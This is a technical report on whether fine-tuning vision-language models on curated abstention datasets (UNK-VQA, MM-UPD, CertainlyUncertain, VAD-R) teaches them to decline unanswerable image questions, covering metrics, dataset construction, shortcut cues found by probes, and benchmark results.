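# Teaching vision-language models to abstain: do curated datasets help under supervised fine-tuning?

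## Abstention, supervised fine-tuning and how success is measured

A vision-language model (VLM), which some papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. A common use is visual question answering, where the model answers a user's question about a picture. VLMs tend to answer every question, including those that cannot be answered from the picture. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) gave eight open-source and three closed-source VLMs a set of photographs with such unanswerable questions, without any instructions about declining. The open-source models declined 11.4% of the time on average, and the closed-source models 16.3%.

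A model abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence or its own knowledge is insufficient. The obvious way to teach abstention is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training the model further on example responses. The examples come from a curated abstention dataset, which pairs questions that an image does not settle with refusals and also includes ordinary questions with ordinary answers. It is not obvious that this teaches a model to recognize missing evidence, because a model that had only learned to refuse more often would do nearly as well on some of the usual tests.

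Suppose a photograph shows a woman with a suitcase on a railway platform, next to a red train and under a sign with the station's name. A model can answer "What colour is the train?" from the picture, but every model should abstain on "Where is she going?" because nothing in the picture settles it. "When did the station open?" has a definite answer, and the sign identifies the station, but the date has to come from what the model learned in training. A model that knows the date should give it, and one that doesn't should abstain, so nobody can write the correct target for that question without first finding out what a particular model knows.

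*Detecting Multimodal Situations with Insufficient Context and Abstaining from Baseless Predictions* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found questions like the one about the woman's destination, paired with reference answers, in several widely used visual question answering datasets. A model trained on such questions learns to guess. For example, one question is why a boat is so messy. The reference answer is "Just got back", which a viewer could know only by having seen what happened earlier. The VLM BLIP-2 answered "Fishing".

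### Refusals with other causes

In a safety refusal, a model declines because its developers judged the request harmful. For example, it may refuse to explain how to pick the lock in a photograph even if it has all the visual evidence it needs. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey mostly of text-only models, uses "abstention" to cover safety refusals as well as unanswerable questions and gaps in knowledge. This report uses the word in a narrower sense that excludes safety refusals.

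The difference can be hard to see in a transcript, because "I can't help with that" fits either cause. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts refusals by whether the response cites missing or unusable visual evidence, cites a safety concern, or gives no clear reason. InternVL3-2B, a small open VLM, refused 125 of 900 visually unanswerable questions when given no added instructions. Of those refusals, 77 cited a problem with the evidence and 48 gave no clear reason. A language model did the sorting, so these counts include any errors it made, but more than a third of the refusals gave no sign that InternVL3-2B had noticed what was missing.

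Some responses are mixed: they both abstain and answer, for instance by saying that the image doesn't show where a woman is going and then suggesting the airport. Whether a test counts a mixed response as an abstention depends on its judging rule, so two papers can report different refusal rates for similar behaviour.

### Selective prediction

An older approach, selective prediction, leaves the answering model unchanged and filters its answers. The method goes back to C. K. Chow's papers on character recognition in 1957 and on the reject option in 1970. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) brought it to visual question answering. One function produces an answer, and a second estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. The system shows the answer only if the estimate reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of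 questions the system answers, and usually lowers *risk*, the error rate among those answers.

Early results were discouraging. CLIP-ViL, one of the better models of its day, reached about 70% accuracy on the VQA v2 dataset when it had to answer every question. When Whitehead and colleagues used the model's own answer probabilities as the confidence estimate and limited risk to 1%, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions. A separately trained selector, using representations of the image, question and answer together, raised that to about 15.7%. A perfect selector would have let the model answer 65.7%.

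Confidence thresholds differ from SFT in two ways. First, an operator can adjust a threshold without retraining the model, setting it strictly for a blind user who can't check the answer and loosely for a trivia game. SFT builds the decision to abstain into the model's weights, and the model then outputs a refusal as ordinary text. Second, as Liu and colleagues point out, abstaining at low confidence doesn't help when a question can't be answered from the image but the model answers with high confidence anyway. BLIP-2, for example, could have high confidence in its answer about the fishing. Training on refusal targets can in principle teach a model to abstain on such questions, which is a real argument for curated data.

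### What the training loss asks for

In SFT the model receives an image $i$ and a question $q$, and a written target response consisting of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of those tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, i,\, q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i, q)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the next target token given the image, the question and the earlier target tokens. If the target is "red" and the model assigns that token a probability of 0.8, the token contributes −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.02, it would contribute about 3.91. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average.

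The same formula applies when the target is a refusal, such as "The image does not show where she is going." Before training, the model probably gives most of its probability to openings such as "She is going to", so the first tokens of the refusal have a high loss and produce a large gradient that raises their probability. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, this takes probability away from the guess. The rest of the refusal is fairly predictable from its opening, so the first few tokens mostly determine whether the model answers or abstains.

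The supervised fine-tuning loss does not account for whether a question is answerable or whether the model would have answered it correctly. If the model could have correctly said when the station opened, but the dataset pairs that question with "I don't know", training lowers the probability of the correct answer just as it would for a false one. The model can therefore learn when to refuse only from the contrast between examples with refusals and examples with answers.

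A small calculation shows how much depends on that contrast. Suppose that a share $s$ of the training targets are refusals, and that the model can find no usable difference between the questions with refusals and the questions with answers. Let $r$ be the probability that it opens with a refusal. The average loss on that opening choice is

$$-s\ln r-(1-s)\ln(1-r),$$

which is lowest at $r=s$. A model in this position, trained on data that is half refusals, would learn to give a refusal an even chance on every question. To do better it needs a cue that separates the two groups. Comparing the question with the image would supply one. So would a turn of phrase that happens to occur only in the unanswerable questions, and the loss falls equally in either case. A giveaway of this sort is a shortcut, and whether the published datasets contain any decides how much a good test score on them is worth.

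Wen and colleagues report that SFT on refusals improves abstention in text-only models but can also make them decline questions they should answer. They also report that researchers disagree on whether the ability to abstain transfers across tasks. These findings don't establish what happens when the evidence includes an image.

### Why accuracy alone favours guessing

Developers' ordinary training hasn't already taught models to abstain, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the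 same knowledge but says when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language-model benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best. They propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. With a stated confidence target $t$, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is one point at a target of 0.5 and nine at 0.9. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$.

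Their examples use language models rather than VLMs, but the algebra depends only on the scoring rule, so it also holds for questions about images. Whitehead and colleagues had already included a similar penalty in *effective reliability*, a score for visual question answering. It gives credit for answers that are at least partly correct, subtracts a chosen penalty $c$ for each completely wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining. With $c$ at 100, CLIP-ViL scored about −2,163% when it answered every question and 8% with the trained selector.

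The algebra can't show how much leaderboards contribute to a given VLM's tendency to answer rather than abstain. Training data that contains almost nothing but answers would have much the same effect, and He and Chen hypothesize this cause themselves, suggesting that standard training rewards producing content whatever the evidence. Curated refusals directly address the shortage of examples but don't change the incentive leaderboards create, and a developer who fine-tunes on them may see the model's score fall on every benchmark that treats a refusal as an error.

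### Measuring abstention

A test with both answerable and unanswerable questions has five possible outcomes per question. On an answerable question, the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. On an unanswerable question, it can abstain or give an answer, which is always an error. The following example uses invented counts for a test with 100 questions of each type.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
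|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, before tuning | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Answerable, after tuning | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Unanswerable, before tuning | – | 88 | 12 |
| Unanswerable, after tuning | – | 10 | 90 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions | 12% | 90% |
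| Abstention precision | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all abstentions | 100% | 72% |
| Abstention F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 21% | 80% |
| Abstention rate on answerable questions | abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions | 0% | 35% |
| Action accuracy | correct choices between answering and abstaining ÷ all questions | 56% | 77.5% |
| Correct outcomes | correct answers plus abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all questions | 41% | 70% |

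Papers define metrics differently, which can change the results. Wen and colleagues print a formula for recall whose denominator also includes answerable questions that the model answered wrongly, on the view that it should have abstained on those too. By that formula, the tuned model's recall is 78%, not 90%.

Strictly, over-abstention means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly, and the table does not show how often this happened. The tuned model abstained on 35 answerable questions. If its other answers stayed the same, 20 of those abstentions replaced correct answers, which is a loss. The other 15 replaced wrong answers, which is arguably an improvement, though the score for correct outcomes does not count it. Separating the two kinds of abstention requires a record of how the same model answered each question before tuning.

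Abstention F1 is an unreliable summary because a model can score well by refusing every question. On this test, such a model would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67%. That is three times the score of the untuned model, even though the untuned model got 70 questions right.

Action accuracy ignores content, so a wrong colour for the train still counts as a correct decision to answer. He and Chen report a separate content accuracy, which requires a correct answer or, for an abstention, a valid explanation of what the image lacks. One baseline in their study, LVLM-LP, detects unanswerable questions, inserts a fixed apology ending in "because" and has an untuned 3-billion-parameter model finish the sentence. Its action accuracy was 81.3%, but its content accuracy was only 26.0%. The same model with no abstention method had a content accuracy of 30.0%.

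*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure. It pairs ordinary multiple-choice questions with altered versions that have no correct option or whose image is unrelated to the question. *Dual accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly, so a model that always answers scores close to zero and one that always refuses scores zero. On pairs made by deleting the correct option, LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM of that period, had a dual accuracy of 0.6%, although it got 74.4% of the ordinary questions right with a prompt suited to them. The corresponding figures for GPT-4V were 49.0% and 80.0%. Newer models have replaced both, but these gaps show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model abstains.

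### How a balanced test can hide a loss

In the invented example, correct outcomes rise from 41% to 70%. A paper could fairly report that as a large gain, but the figures are for a test in which half of the questions are unanswerable. He and Chen's benchmark has the same proportion, pairing 926 unanswerable questions with 926 answerable ones. This balance is sensible for diagnosis because it gives enough cases of each type to measure, but it doesn't show how often users ask questions that can't be answered from their pictures.

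Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions in use, and keep the model's behaviour on each type fixed. Correct outcomes before and after tuning are

$$\text{before}=0.70(1-u)+0.12u, \qquad \text{after}=0.50(1-u)+0.90u.$$

At $u=0.05$ the model scores 67.1% before tuning and 52.0% after it, so the same training now lowers the score by 15 points. The two scores are equal where $0.20(1-u)=0.78u$, at about 20% unanswerable questions. Below that share, the untuned model produces more correct outcomes.

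Precision changes even more with the share of unanswerable questions. On the balanced test, 72% of the tuned model's abstentions were on unanswerable questions. When unanswerable questions make up 5% of the total, only about 12% are, so when a user sees a refusal, the question could usually have been answered from the image. Recall stays at 90% because it is calculated only from the unanswerable questions. Dual accuracy doesn't reflect this change either, because it weights the two halves of each pair equally, whatever users actually ask.

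Even at 5%, the tuned model can be defended because it gives far fewer wrong answers than the untuned one (14.8% of all questions against 32.9%). Under the effective reliability score of Whitehead and colleagues, which gives zero for abstaining, the tuned model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.05 times the reward for a correct one. That penalty may well be too low for a user who can't see the picture and is probably too high for someone sorting holiday photographs. A claim that fine-tuning improved abstention therefore needs separate error rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, so that readers can apply the share of unanswerable questions and the penalty that fit their own case.

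## How abstention datasets are made and which shortcuts they contain

Unanswerable questions are hard to collect in bulk. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNK-VQA* that annotators who have to invent them can ask something irrelevant to the image, which a model easily spots. Most dataset builders therefore start with an ordinary question about an ordinary image and change the question, the image or the answer options until no answer fits. These edits leave traces, and a model can use any trace that appears only in the unanswerable examples as a shortcut.

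### Questions from blind users

VizWiz needs no edits, because blind people took its photographs and asked the questions. A user might photograph the back of a packet and ask what is in it. Guo and colleagues report 31,000 examples in the dataset, while *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 33,000. Annotators voted on whether each question had an answer, and sometimes disagreed. When He and Chen took refusal examples from VizWiz for training, they accepted only questions that at least seven of ten annotators had called unanswerable.

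The photographs in VizWiz have real flaws that no editing procedure fully reproduces. Guo and colleagues object that the image often has so little to do with the question that a model can predict the label from the mismatch. A badly aimed photograph is still a good reason to abstain. The greater worry is probably that a model trained on VizWiz learns to react to blur and poor framing, regardless of the question.

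### Edits that people checked

Guo and colleagues built UNK-VQA from VQA v2, a standard dataset of questions about photographs. They used five kinds of edit:

- They replaced a noun in the question with a related one, so that a question about a bridge became one about a tunnel.
- They negated the question, which often leaves it with countless possible answers.
- They replaced the image with a similar one that lacked the objects the question needs.
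- They blacked out the relevant object.
- They covered the relevant object with a patch copied from elsewhere in the image.

They left out yes/no questions, since a negated yes/no question still has an answer. Replacing a noun can make a question sound odd, and a model could learn the shortcut of refusing odd questions. They therefore discarded any edited question to which GPT-2-Large, a text-only language model, assigned a much lower probability than the original. They chose replacement images from the 50 closest matches to the original, because a random image would have made the mismatch obvious.

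An edit doesn't always remove the answer, so at least three crowd workers voted on whether each edited example could still be answered. Many could, and these became the dataset's answerable examples. Every kind of edit therefore occurs among both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. Of the 807 blacked-out examples that He and Chen later tested, 496 were unanswerable and 311 answerable, so a black patch is only weak evidence that the model should abstain.

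The paper describes 10,000 examples, 7,000 of them for training. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) reports that the full release has 99,996 examples and samples 10,000 of them, half answerable and half unanswerable. The crowd workers had also given a reason for each unanswerable label. Of the unanswerable questions in the sample, 34.9% were hard to understand, 23.4% needed higher-level knowledge, 22.6% asked about something missing from the image, and 19.2% had several plausible answers.

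Fewer than a quarter of these refusals are strictly about missing visual evidence. The knowledge category has the same problem as the question about the station's opening date, since its labels reflect what a few crowd workers knew rather than what the model knows. Some researchers therefore derive the labels from a particular model's errors. When Chandu and colleagues used UNK-VQA as a test, they dropped the questions with several plausible answers, reasoning that a model should be able to list the possibilities.

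### Mismatches made by rule

TDIUC, an older visual question answering dataset, has a category of "absurd" questions about objects that are missing from the image. According to Chandu and colleagues, these were made by listing the objects missing from each image and taking questions about them from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, a photograph without a car might be paired with a question about the colour of the car. This method takes almost no effort per question, so the category is large. Chandu and colleagues give its size as 366,000 questions in their text and 336,000 in a table.

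Such mismatches can be easy, though not for every model. Without abstention training, the open VLM Qwen-VL-Chat scored 95.1% on a sample of 5,000, compared with 41.3% on UNK-VQA. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored only 47.4% on the same kind of sample. Models that already do well without abstention training can't learn much from such a dataset.

MM-UPD, the benchmark that Miyai and colleagues score with dual accuracy, was also built using rules and then checked manually. They started with MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images, and removed the 13% of questions that GPT-4 or a human could answer without the image. They then made three kinds of unanswerable question, which the railway photograph from the previous section can illustrate.

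In the absent-answer type, the correct option is deleted. For example, "What colour is the train?" might keep the options blue, green and yellow although the train is red. Questions were discarded if a remaining option was nearly right, such as "colleagues" when the deleted answer was "friends", and 820 remained. In the incompatible-answers type, which has 919 questions, the options come from another question, so the choices for the train's colour might be moods or professions. In the incompatible-image type, the question and options stay together but the image is a random one, perhaps of a kitchen. Questions beginning "How many" were removed because "none" is a correct answer for almost any picture, and 356 questions remained.

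For fine-tuning, Miyai and colleagues applied the same rules to A-OKVQA, a separate multiple-choice dataset. They settled on 10,000 examples, of which 60% were ordinary questions, 20% lacked the correct option and 20% had the wrong image. For the unanswerable questions, the target response was "I cannot answer" when the prompt offered no option for declining. They also varied the number of options between two and four so that the model would not depend on that number.

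Researchers still use methods of this kind. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) makes unanswerable questions from GQA, a dataset that lists the objects in each image, by swapping images, asking about absent objects, inserting false premises and deleting correct answer options. It uses these examples to locate activity related to abstention inside a model, not for SFT, but constructing them this way carries the same risks in either use.

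### CertainlyUncertain

Chandu and colleagues built CertainlyUncertain to get more variety than rules provide and more examples than people could write. It has about 178,000 questions on 95,800 images and is one of the few large datasets built specifically for training. The data comes in contrastive pairs, which match each example that has a refusal with a similar one that has an answer. One pipeline makes pairs by editing images, and another makes them from captions.

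The image pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model finds the queried object. GPT-4 reads a question and answer from VQA v2 and names the object without which the question would lose its answer. For "What brand of bike can you see?", that is the bike. If removal wouldn't help, GPT-4 is supposed to return nothing. A viewer can still tell that a woman is standing on the floor, for example, even if part of the floor is missing. For images from GQA, the existing annotations identify the object.
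2. Grounded-SAM, a system that outlines objects named in text, produces a mask of the object, which the pipeline widens slightly.
3. LaMa, an inpainting model, fills the masked area with plausible background.
4. GPT-4V receives the original and the edited image and writes a question that only the original can answer. For GQA images, the pipeline keeps the existing question and substitutes one of four stock refusals, such as "I don't know" or a statement that the image contains no such object.

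This produced about 30,000 examples from VQA v2, split into 24,000 for training and 6,000 for testing, and another 53,000 training examples from GQA.

In the caption pipeline, GPT-4 receives a detailed description of an image instead of the image itself. The description comes from DOCCI, a collection of about 15,000 images with human-written captions. The prompt also defines one type of uncertainty and gives a few worked examples. GPT-4 then writes one answerable and one unanswerable question about the image. The table shows all five types of uncertainty, with examples from the prompts. Its counts include the answerable questions.

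| Type | Why the question has no answer | Unanswerable example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It needs facts from outside the image | "How many calories in this meal?" | 24,200 |
| Complexity | Working out the answer is too laborious | "How many tree leaves are seen in the image?" | 24,200 |
| Extraneous | The pipeline has removed the object | "What color is the car?" | 81,300 |
| Temporal | It asks about the future or an unseen past | "Are the two people riding the horses going to fall?" | 24,200 |
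| Ambiguity | It has several possible readings | "What is the giraffe doing?" (two giraffes) | 24,200 |

Chandu and colleagues class knowledge, complexity and extraneous questions as epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce. They class temporal and ambiguous questions as aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the situation. The distinction is not strict, since an answer to "Which giraffe do you mean?" would fully resolve the ambiguity in the last example.

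That example also fits poorly with how Chandu and colleagues treated UNK-VQA, where they dropped questions with several plausible answers because listing those answers would be correct. Here, the caption describes one giraffe eating and the other standing by a tree, so a model could describe both, yet the prompt's reference answer calls the question unanswerable. A model that learns to give such answers may become less useful.

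The image pipeline has a different weakness, since errors can enter at any of four successive steps. For example, the mask may cover the wrong object, or the inpainting may leave enough of the right object visible to answer the question. One author therefore reviewed the 6,000 test examples from VQA v2 and removed about 1,200 as invalid, leaving 4,800. The rest of the dataset is unfiltered. If the 24,000 training examples from the same pipeline have the same error rate, about 4,800 of them are faulty, and some of these teach the model to refuse even though the object is still visible. The GQA examples may be cleaner because their masks start from hand-annotated positions.

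Another risk with the caption-based questions is that the image may show the answer to a question the caption doesn't settle, and GPT-4 had no way to check. DOCCI's unusually thorough captions should make this less common, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Predicting the label from half of the input

None of these checks shows whether a model could guess the labels without comparing question and image. He and Chen tested this by withholding either the image or the question. They fed examples to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM whose weights they kept fixed, and recorded its internal activations at the last token of the prompt. They then trained probes, which were small two-layer neural networks, to predict from these activations whether the question was answerable. For question-only probes, the prompt contained the question and any answer options but no image, while for image-only probes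 it contained the image but no question. They scored each probe on held-out examples.

The question-only probe was right 90.17% of the time on MM-UPD as a whole, but the breakdown by type is more informative. Its last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Dataset and type | Examples | Question-only | Image-only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, correct option deleted | 5,537 | 99.84% | 57.40% | 57.4% |
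| MM-UPD, options from another question | 7,052 | 98.10% | 50.00% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, random image | 2,656 | 50.01% | 74.71% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, program code | 480 | 57.29% | 61.88% | 55.4% |
| TUBench, geometry | 974 | 77.24% | 50.00% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, tables | 400 | 50.00% | 99.67% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, general visual questions | 500 | 77.93% | 50.13% | 50.0% |
| UNK-VQA, all types | 11,036 | 54.04% | 52.59% | 54.3% |
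| VAD-R | 300 | 48.22% | 47.56% | 50.0% |

The image-only figure for UNK-VQA comes from 2,984 examples, on which guessing would score 53.4%. VAD-R is He and Chen's own benchmark.

TUBench is a test set of 2,354 questions about code, geometry, tables and general images. For its table questions, the builders blanked out cells that the calculation needs. The question apparently stays the same whether or not the cells are blank, so the question-only probe performs at chance, but blank cells predict the label almost perfectly. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse whenever a table has a blank cell, even if the user asks about a different row.

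Most of the datasets in the table follow this pattern. When a builder edits only the image or only the question, the unedited part can't reveal the label, but the edited part usually does.

UNK-VQA is the exception. The probe's accuracy was 54.04%, slightly below the 54.3% it would have scored by always predicting "unanswerable". Averaged over the two classes, its accuracy was 50.02%. The most likely reason is that crowd workers sorted the examples after the editing, which left every kind of edit in both groups. The one hint of a remaining shortcut is that the image-only probe had an AUROC of 64.89% on blacked-out images. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 50% is chance. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only 207 images and the same probe's class-averaged accuracy was below 50%.

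A low score on these probes doesn't prove that a dataset is good, because labels that were pure noise would also score low. Kim and colleagues tried to predict answerability on their balanced UNK-VQA sample from the question and image together, using signals such as the model's confidence in its answer, the similarity of image and question, and combinations of internal features. They trained on 7,000 examples and tested on 2,000, and the AUROC stayed between about 0.50 and 0.54. Their model, InstructBLIP, is old and they did not fine-tune it, so a better model might predict the labels more accurately from the same data. But if the label is almost unpredictable even from the question and image together, failing to predict it from either one alone is weak evidence that the dataset has no shortcuts. Some of the labels may be inconsistent, which wouldn't be surprising, since "hard to understand"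 is the most common reason for them.

### When a cue in the text is legitimate

A model that detects incompatible options from the text alone is doing the task properly. If the question is "What colour is the train?" and the options are teacher, nurse and pilot, the text is enough to show that none of them fits. The 98.10% on this type therefore does not indicate a leak. Since the type makes up 46% of the MM-UPD examples in the test, it accounts for much of the overall 90.17%.

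In the absent-answer type, by contrast, only the picture can show that the right option is missing. If the options are blue, green and yellow, a reader with the text alone shouldn't be able to tell, yet the probe reached 99.84%. He and Chen attribute the high scores on MM-UPD's text to the deletion of options and to standardized wording. Their counts suggest that one specific cue is the number of options. They list 3,178 answerable and 2,359 unanswerable examples of this type, a difference of 819, and the benchmark has 820 such questions. That is roughly the difference one would expect if each question appeared once for every position of its options, as in MM-UPD's scoring procedure, and each altered question had one option fewer. Many of the labels could then be predicted from the number of options, though this probably can't explain all of the 99.84%.

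A useful test for a shortcut is whether a careful person would need the hidden half of the input, either the image or the question, to decide whether the question can be answered. By that test, the blank table cells are a real shortcut, because a gap matters only if the question asks about it. The random images are also a shortcut, because the kind of picture shouldn't determine whether a question about it has an answer. The image-only probe reached 74.71% on them, which He and Chen attribute to the images coming from different sources.

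The criterion also applies to CertainlyUncertain, which He and Chen did not probe. Most people could recognize "Are the two people riding the horses going to fall?" as unanswerable without looking at the image, because a still photograph can't show what happens next. A model can correctly learn to decline predictions from the wording alone without learning to check pictures, so a high score on the temporal type shouldn't count as evidence that it has learned to check them.

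Other cues in that dataset would be harder to justify. In the caption-based pairs, both questions concern the same image, so any shortcut must be in the wording. For the knowledge and temporal types, the prompts tell GPT-4 to make the two questions as similar as possible. For the complexity and ambiguity types, they ask for an answerable question with "a convoluted framing", which could teach a model to treat convoluted wording as a sign that a question is answerable. In the image-based training pairs, all 38,200 inpainted images come with refusals, so any visible trace of inpainting would be a perfect cue to refuse.

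Chandu and colleagues anticipated the inpainting problem. They tried removing a random, irrelevant object from images in the answerable group, so that inpainting no longer predicted refusal. Performance didn't change much, and they left this step out of the final dataset. This is the right kind of control and the result is favourable, but they report no figures. Question-only and image-only probes on CertainlyUncertain would be easy to run and would largely show whether a model can learn when to refuse from either input alone.

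A probe's success also shows only that a cue exists, not that a fine-tuned VLM relies on it. For example, Miyai and colleagues varied the number of options in their training set, so a model trained on it should be less likely to learn to refuse when the list is short, even if list length predicts labels in their benchmark. They also left the incompatible-answers type out of training because they found that the other two types covered it. Shortcuts in test sets and shortcuts in training sets are separate problems, and the published probes mostly concern test sets.

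### What it costs to filter shortcuts out

He and Chen designed VAD-R to avoid these cues. It uses unedited photographs from DOCCI, so there are no masks or blank cells to find. The questions are unanswerable because of what the photograph shows. For the railway picture, an unanswerable question might be how many passengers are in the last carriage, when the carriage is too far away to count them.

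A large VLM, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote the candidate questions, each with a step-by-step explanation, and an initial quality filter left 30,386. He and Chen then trained a question-only probe to predict the answerability labels and measured its loss on each question. A high loss means the wording doesn't reveal the label or suggests the wrong one. They kept roughly the highest-loss third of each category, 8,357 questions in all, of which 4,066 were labeled "unanswerable".

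Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then used the image and explanation for each of those 4,066 questions to score whether the evidence was really missing. Only 926 reached the required score of 0.8 out of 1. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the benchmark to 1,852, split into 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing. A human expert checked 100 of the test questions and found 93 fully correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline.

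The shortcut filter may be part of the reason the last step removed 77% of the unanswerable candidates. If the question-writing model wrongly labels an ordinary question as unanswerable, the probe will tend to predict "answerable" and incur a high loss, so the filter keeps the question. The verification step is meant to catch these errors, but it covered only the unanswerable candidates. The filter should also have raised the share of wrong labels among the answerable candidates, for which the main safeguard is the human check of 100 questions.

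The near-chance probe scores on the finished benchmark are limited evidence that its questions lack textual cues, because He and Chen selected the questions to be hard for the same kind of probe, a two-layer question-only probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A different text model might still detect cues. The final probes also used only the 300 test questions, so each trained on about 240 examples, compared with about 12,000 for the MM-UPD probes. An accuracy measured on 300 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

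Better evidence that VAD-R's labels are at least meaningful comes from a simple probe of the same model, which scored about 92% on the development questions (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) when the image was included. The labels are therefore predictable from question and image together, which Kim and colleagues could not show for UNK-VQA. This probe scored more than 40 points above the question-only result. It also trained on more questions (1,226 instead of 240), but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

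These steps leave a small dataset. The final benchmark contains 6% of the 30,386 candidates, and its training split has 613 unanswerable questions. CertainlyUncertain has about 76,600, or 125 times as many. The steps also narrow coverage. Among VAD-R's unanswerable questions, 52% involve something too small or too low in resolution and 44% something hidden from view (a question can have more than one label), while only 16 questions need information from outside the image. A filter that removes questions whose wording reveals whether they are answerable will tend to remove those about the future or outside facts, although these are also good reasons to abstain.

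To train their own model, He and Chen had to add 3,406 examples from other datasets, nearly three times as many as VAD-R provides. The 1,703 answerable questions they added all come from ScienceQA, a dataset of school science questions, and the 1,703 unanswerable ones all come from VizWiz. A model could tell the two groups apart by whether the picture looks like teaching material or a casual snapshot, which is a shortcut as obvious as the blank cells in TUBench. In He and Chen's method, the model first outputs a token that commits it to answering or abstaining. They limit the shortcut's effect by excluding this token from the loss on the added examples, although the refusal texts stay in the loss. Plain SFT on the same mixture would lack this protection because it has no separate decision token to exclude.

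## What fine-tuning gains on the kind of question it was trained on

Models fine-tuned on these datasets do much better than before on new questions of the kind used in training, often by 15 points or more. Chandu and colleagues showed this with CertainlyUncertain, and Miyai and colleagues with their altered A-OKVQA questions. The most recent example is KoNA, a September 2026 dataset from *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026). Its queries combine a part the model should answer with a part it should decline. One asks for the shape of a spice jar and the brand name on its unreadable label.

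| | CertainlyUncertain | MM-UPD | KoNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-VL-Chat; LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B) | LLaVA-NeXT (13B, 34B) | InternVL3-2B; Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| Training examples | 153,200 | 10,000 | 1,200, then 100 for reinforcement learning |
| Share with something to decline | 50% | 40% | 92% |
| Test questions | Held-out questions from the same pipeline | Same rules, applied to a different dataset | Held-out questions from the same pipeline |

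The experiments in the first two columns date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. KoNA's models are from 2025, but they are small.

### What to compare a fine-tuned model with

Researchers can test what the unanswerable questions contribute by giving two copies of the same model the same amount of fine-tuning, one on the curated data and the other on ordinary instruction data (questions and requests with normal answers). If the first copy abstains better, the curated data is the likely reason. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show this, because further training on almost any decent data changes a model.

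Chandu and colleagues come closest to this. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen-VL-Chat on CertainlyUncertain, on the instruction data used for the LLaVA models, and on both together. Each run used the same settings and made one pass through its data with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A larger dataset takes more updates per pass, so the runs may have differed in their number of updates.

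On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, training on CertainlyUncertain and the LLaVA data together raised Qwen-VL-Chat's F1 score from 81.30% to 85.78%. Training on the LLaVA data alone raised it to 85.61%, so without this control, most of the gain could be wrongly credited to learning to abstain.

### Results on CertainlyUncertain's own test questions

The held-out split has about 12,300 unanswerable and 12,500 answerable questions. A language model, Mistral-7B, classifies each response as a refusal or not, and in a check on 100 examples it was right 98% of the time. Refusing an unanswerable question earns full credit. An answer to an answerable question earns full, half or no credit depending on how well it matches the reference.

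The table gives results for Qwen-VL-Chat. Calibration error is the gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, and the paper reports it for "I don't know" cases. To measure confidence, Chandu and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes".

| Method | Data | Accuracy | F1 for refusals | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
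| No training | – | 63.87% | 66.13% | 0.79 |
| Probability threshold | – | 66.91% | 73.40% | 0.62 |
| SFT | LRV | 55.86% | 54.65% | 0.73 |
| SFT | LLaVA | 62.61% | 61.63% | 0.68 |
| SFT | CertainlyUncertain | 78.59% | 85.48% | 0.31 |
| SFT | CertainlyUncertain and LLaVA | 79.74% | 86.11% | 0.37 |
| R-tuning | LLaVA | 67.11% | 71.36% | 0.75 |
| R-tuning | CertainlyUncertain | 78.26% | 85.81% | 0.37 |
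| R-tuning | CertainlyUncertain and LLaVA | 77.57% | 85.37% | 0.29 |
| Preference optimization | MMInstruction | 61.52% | 62.02% | 0.70 |
| Preference optimization | CertainlyUncertain | 69.30% | 74.30% | 0.78 |
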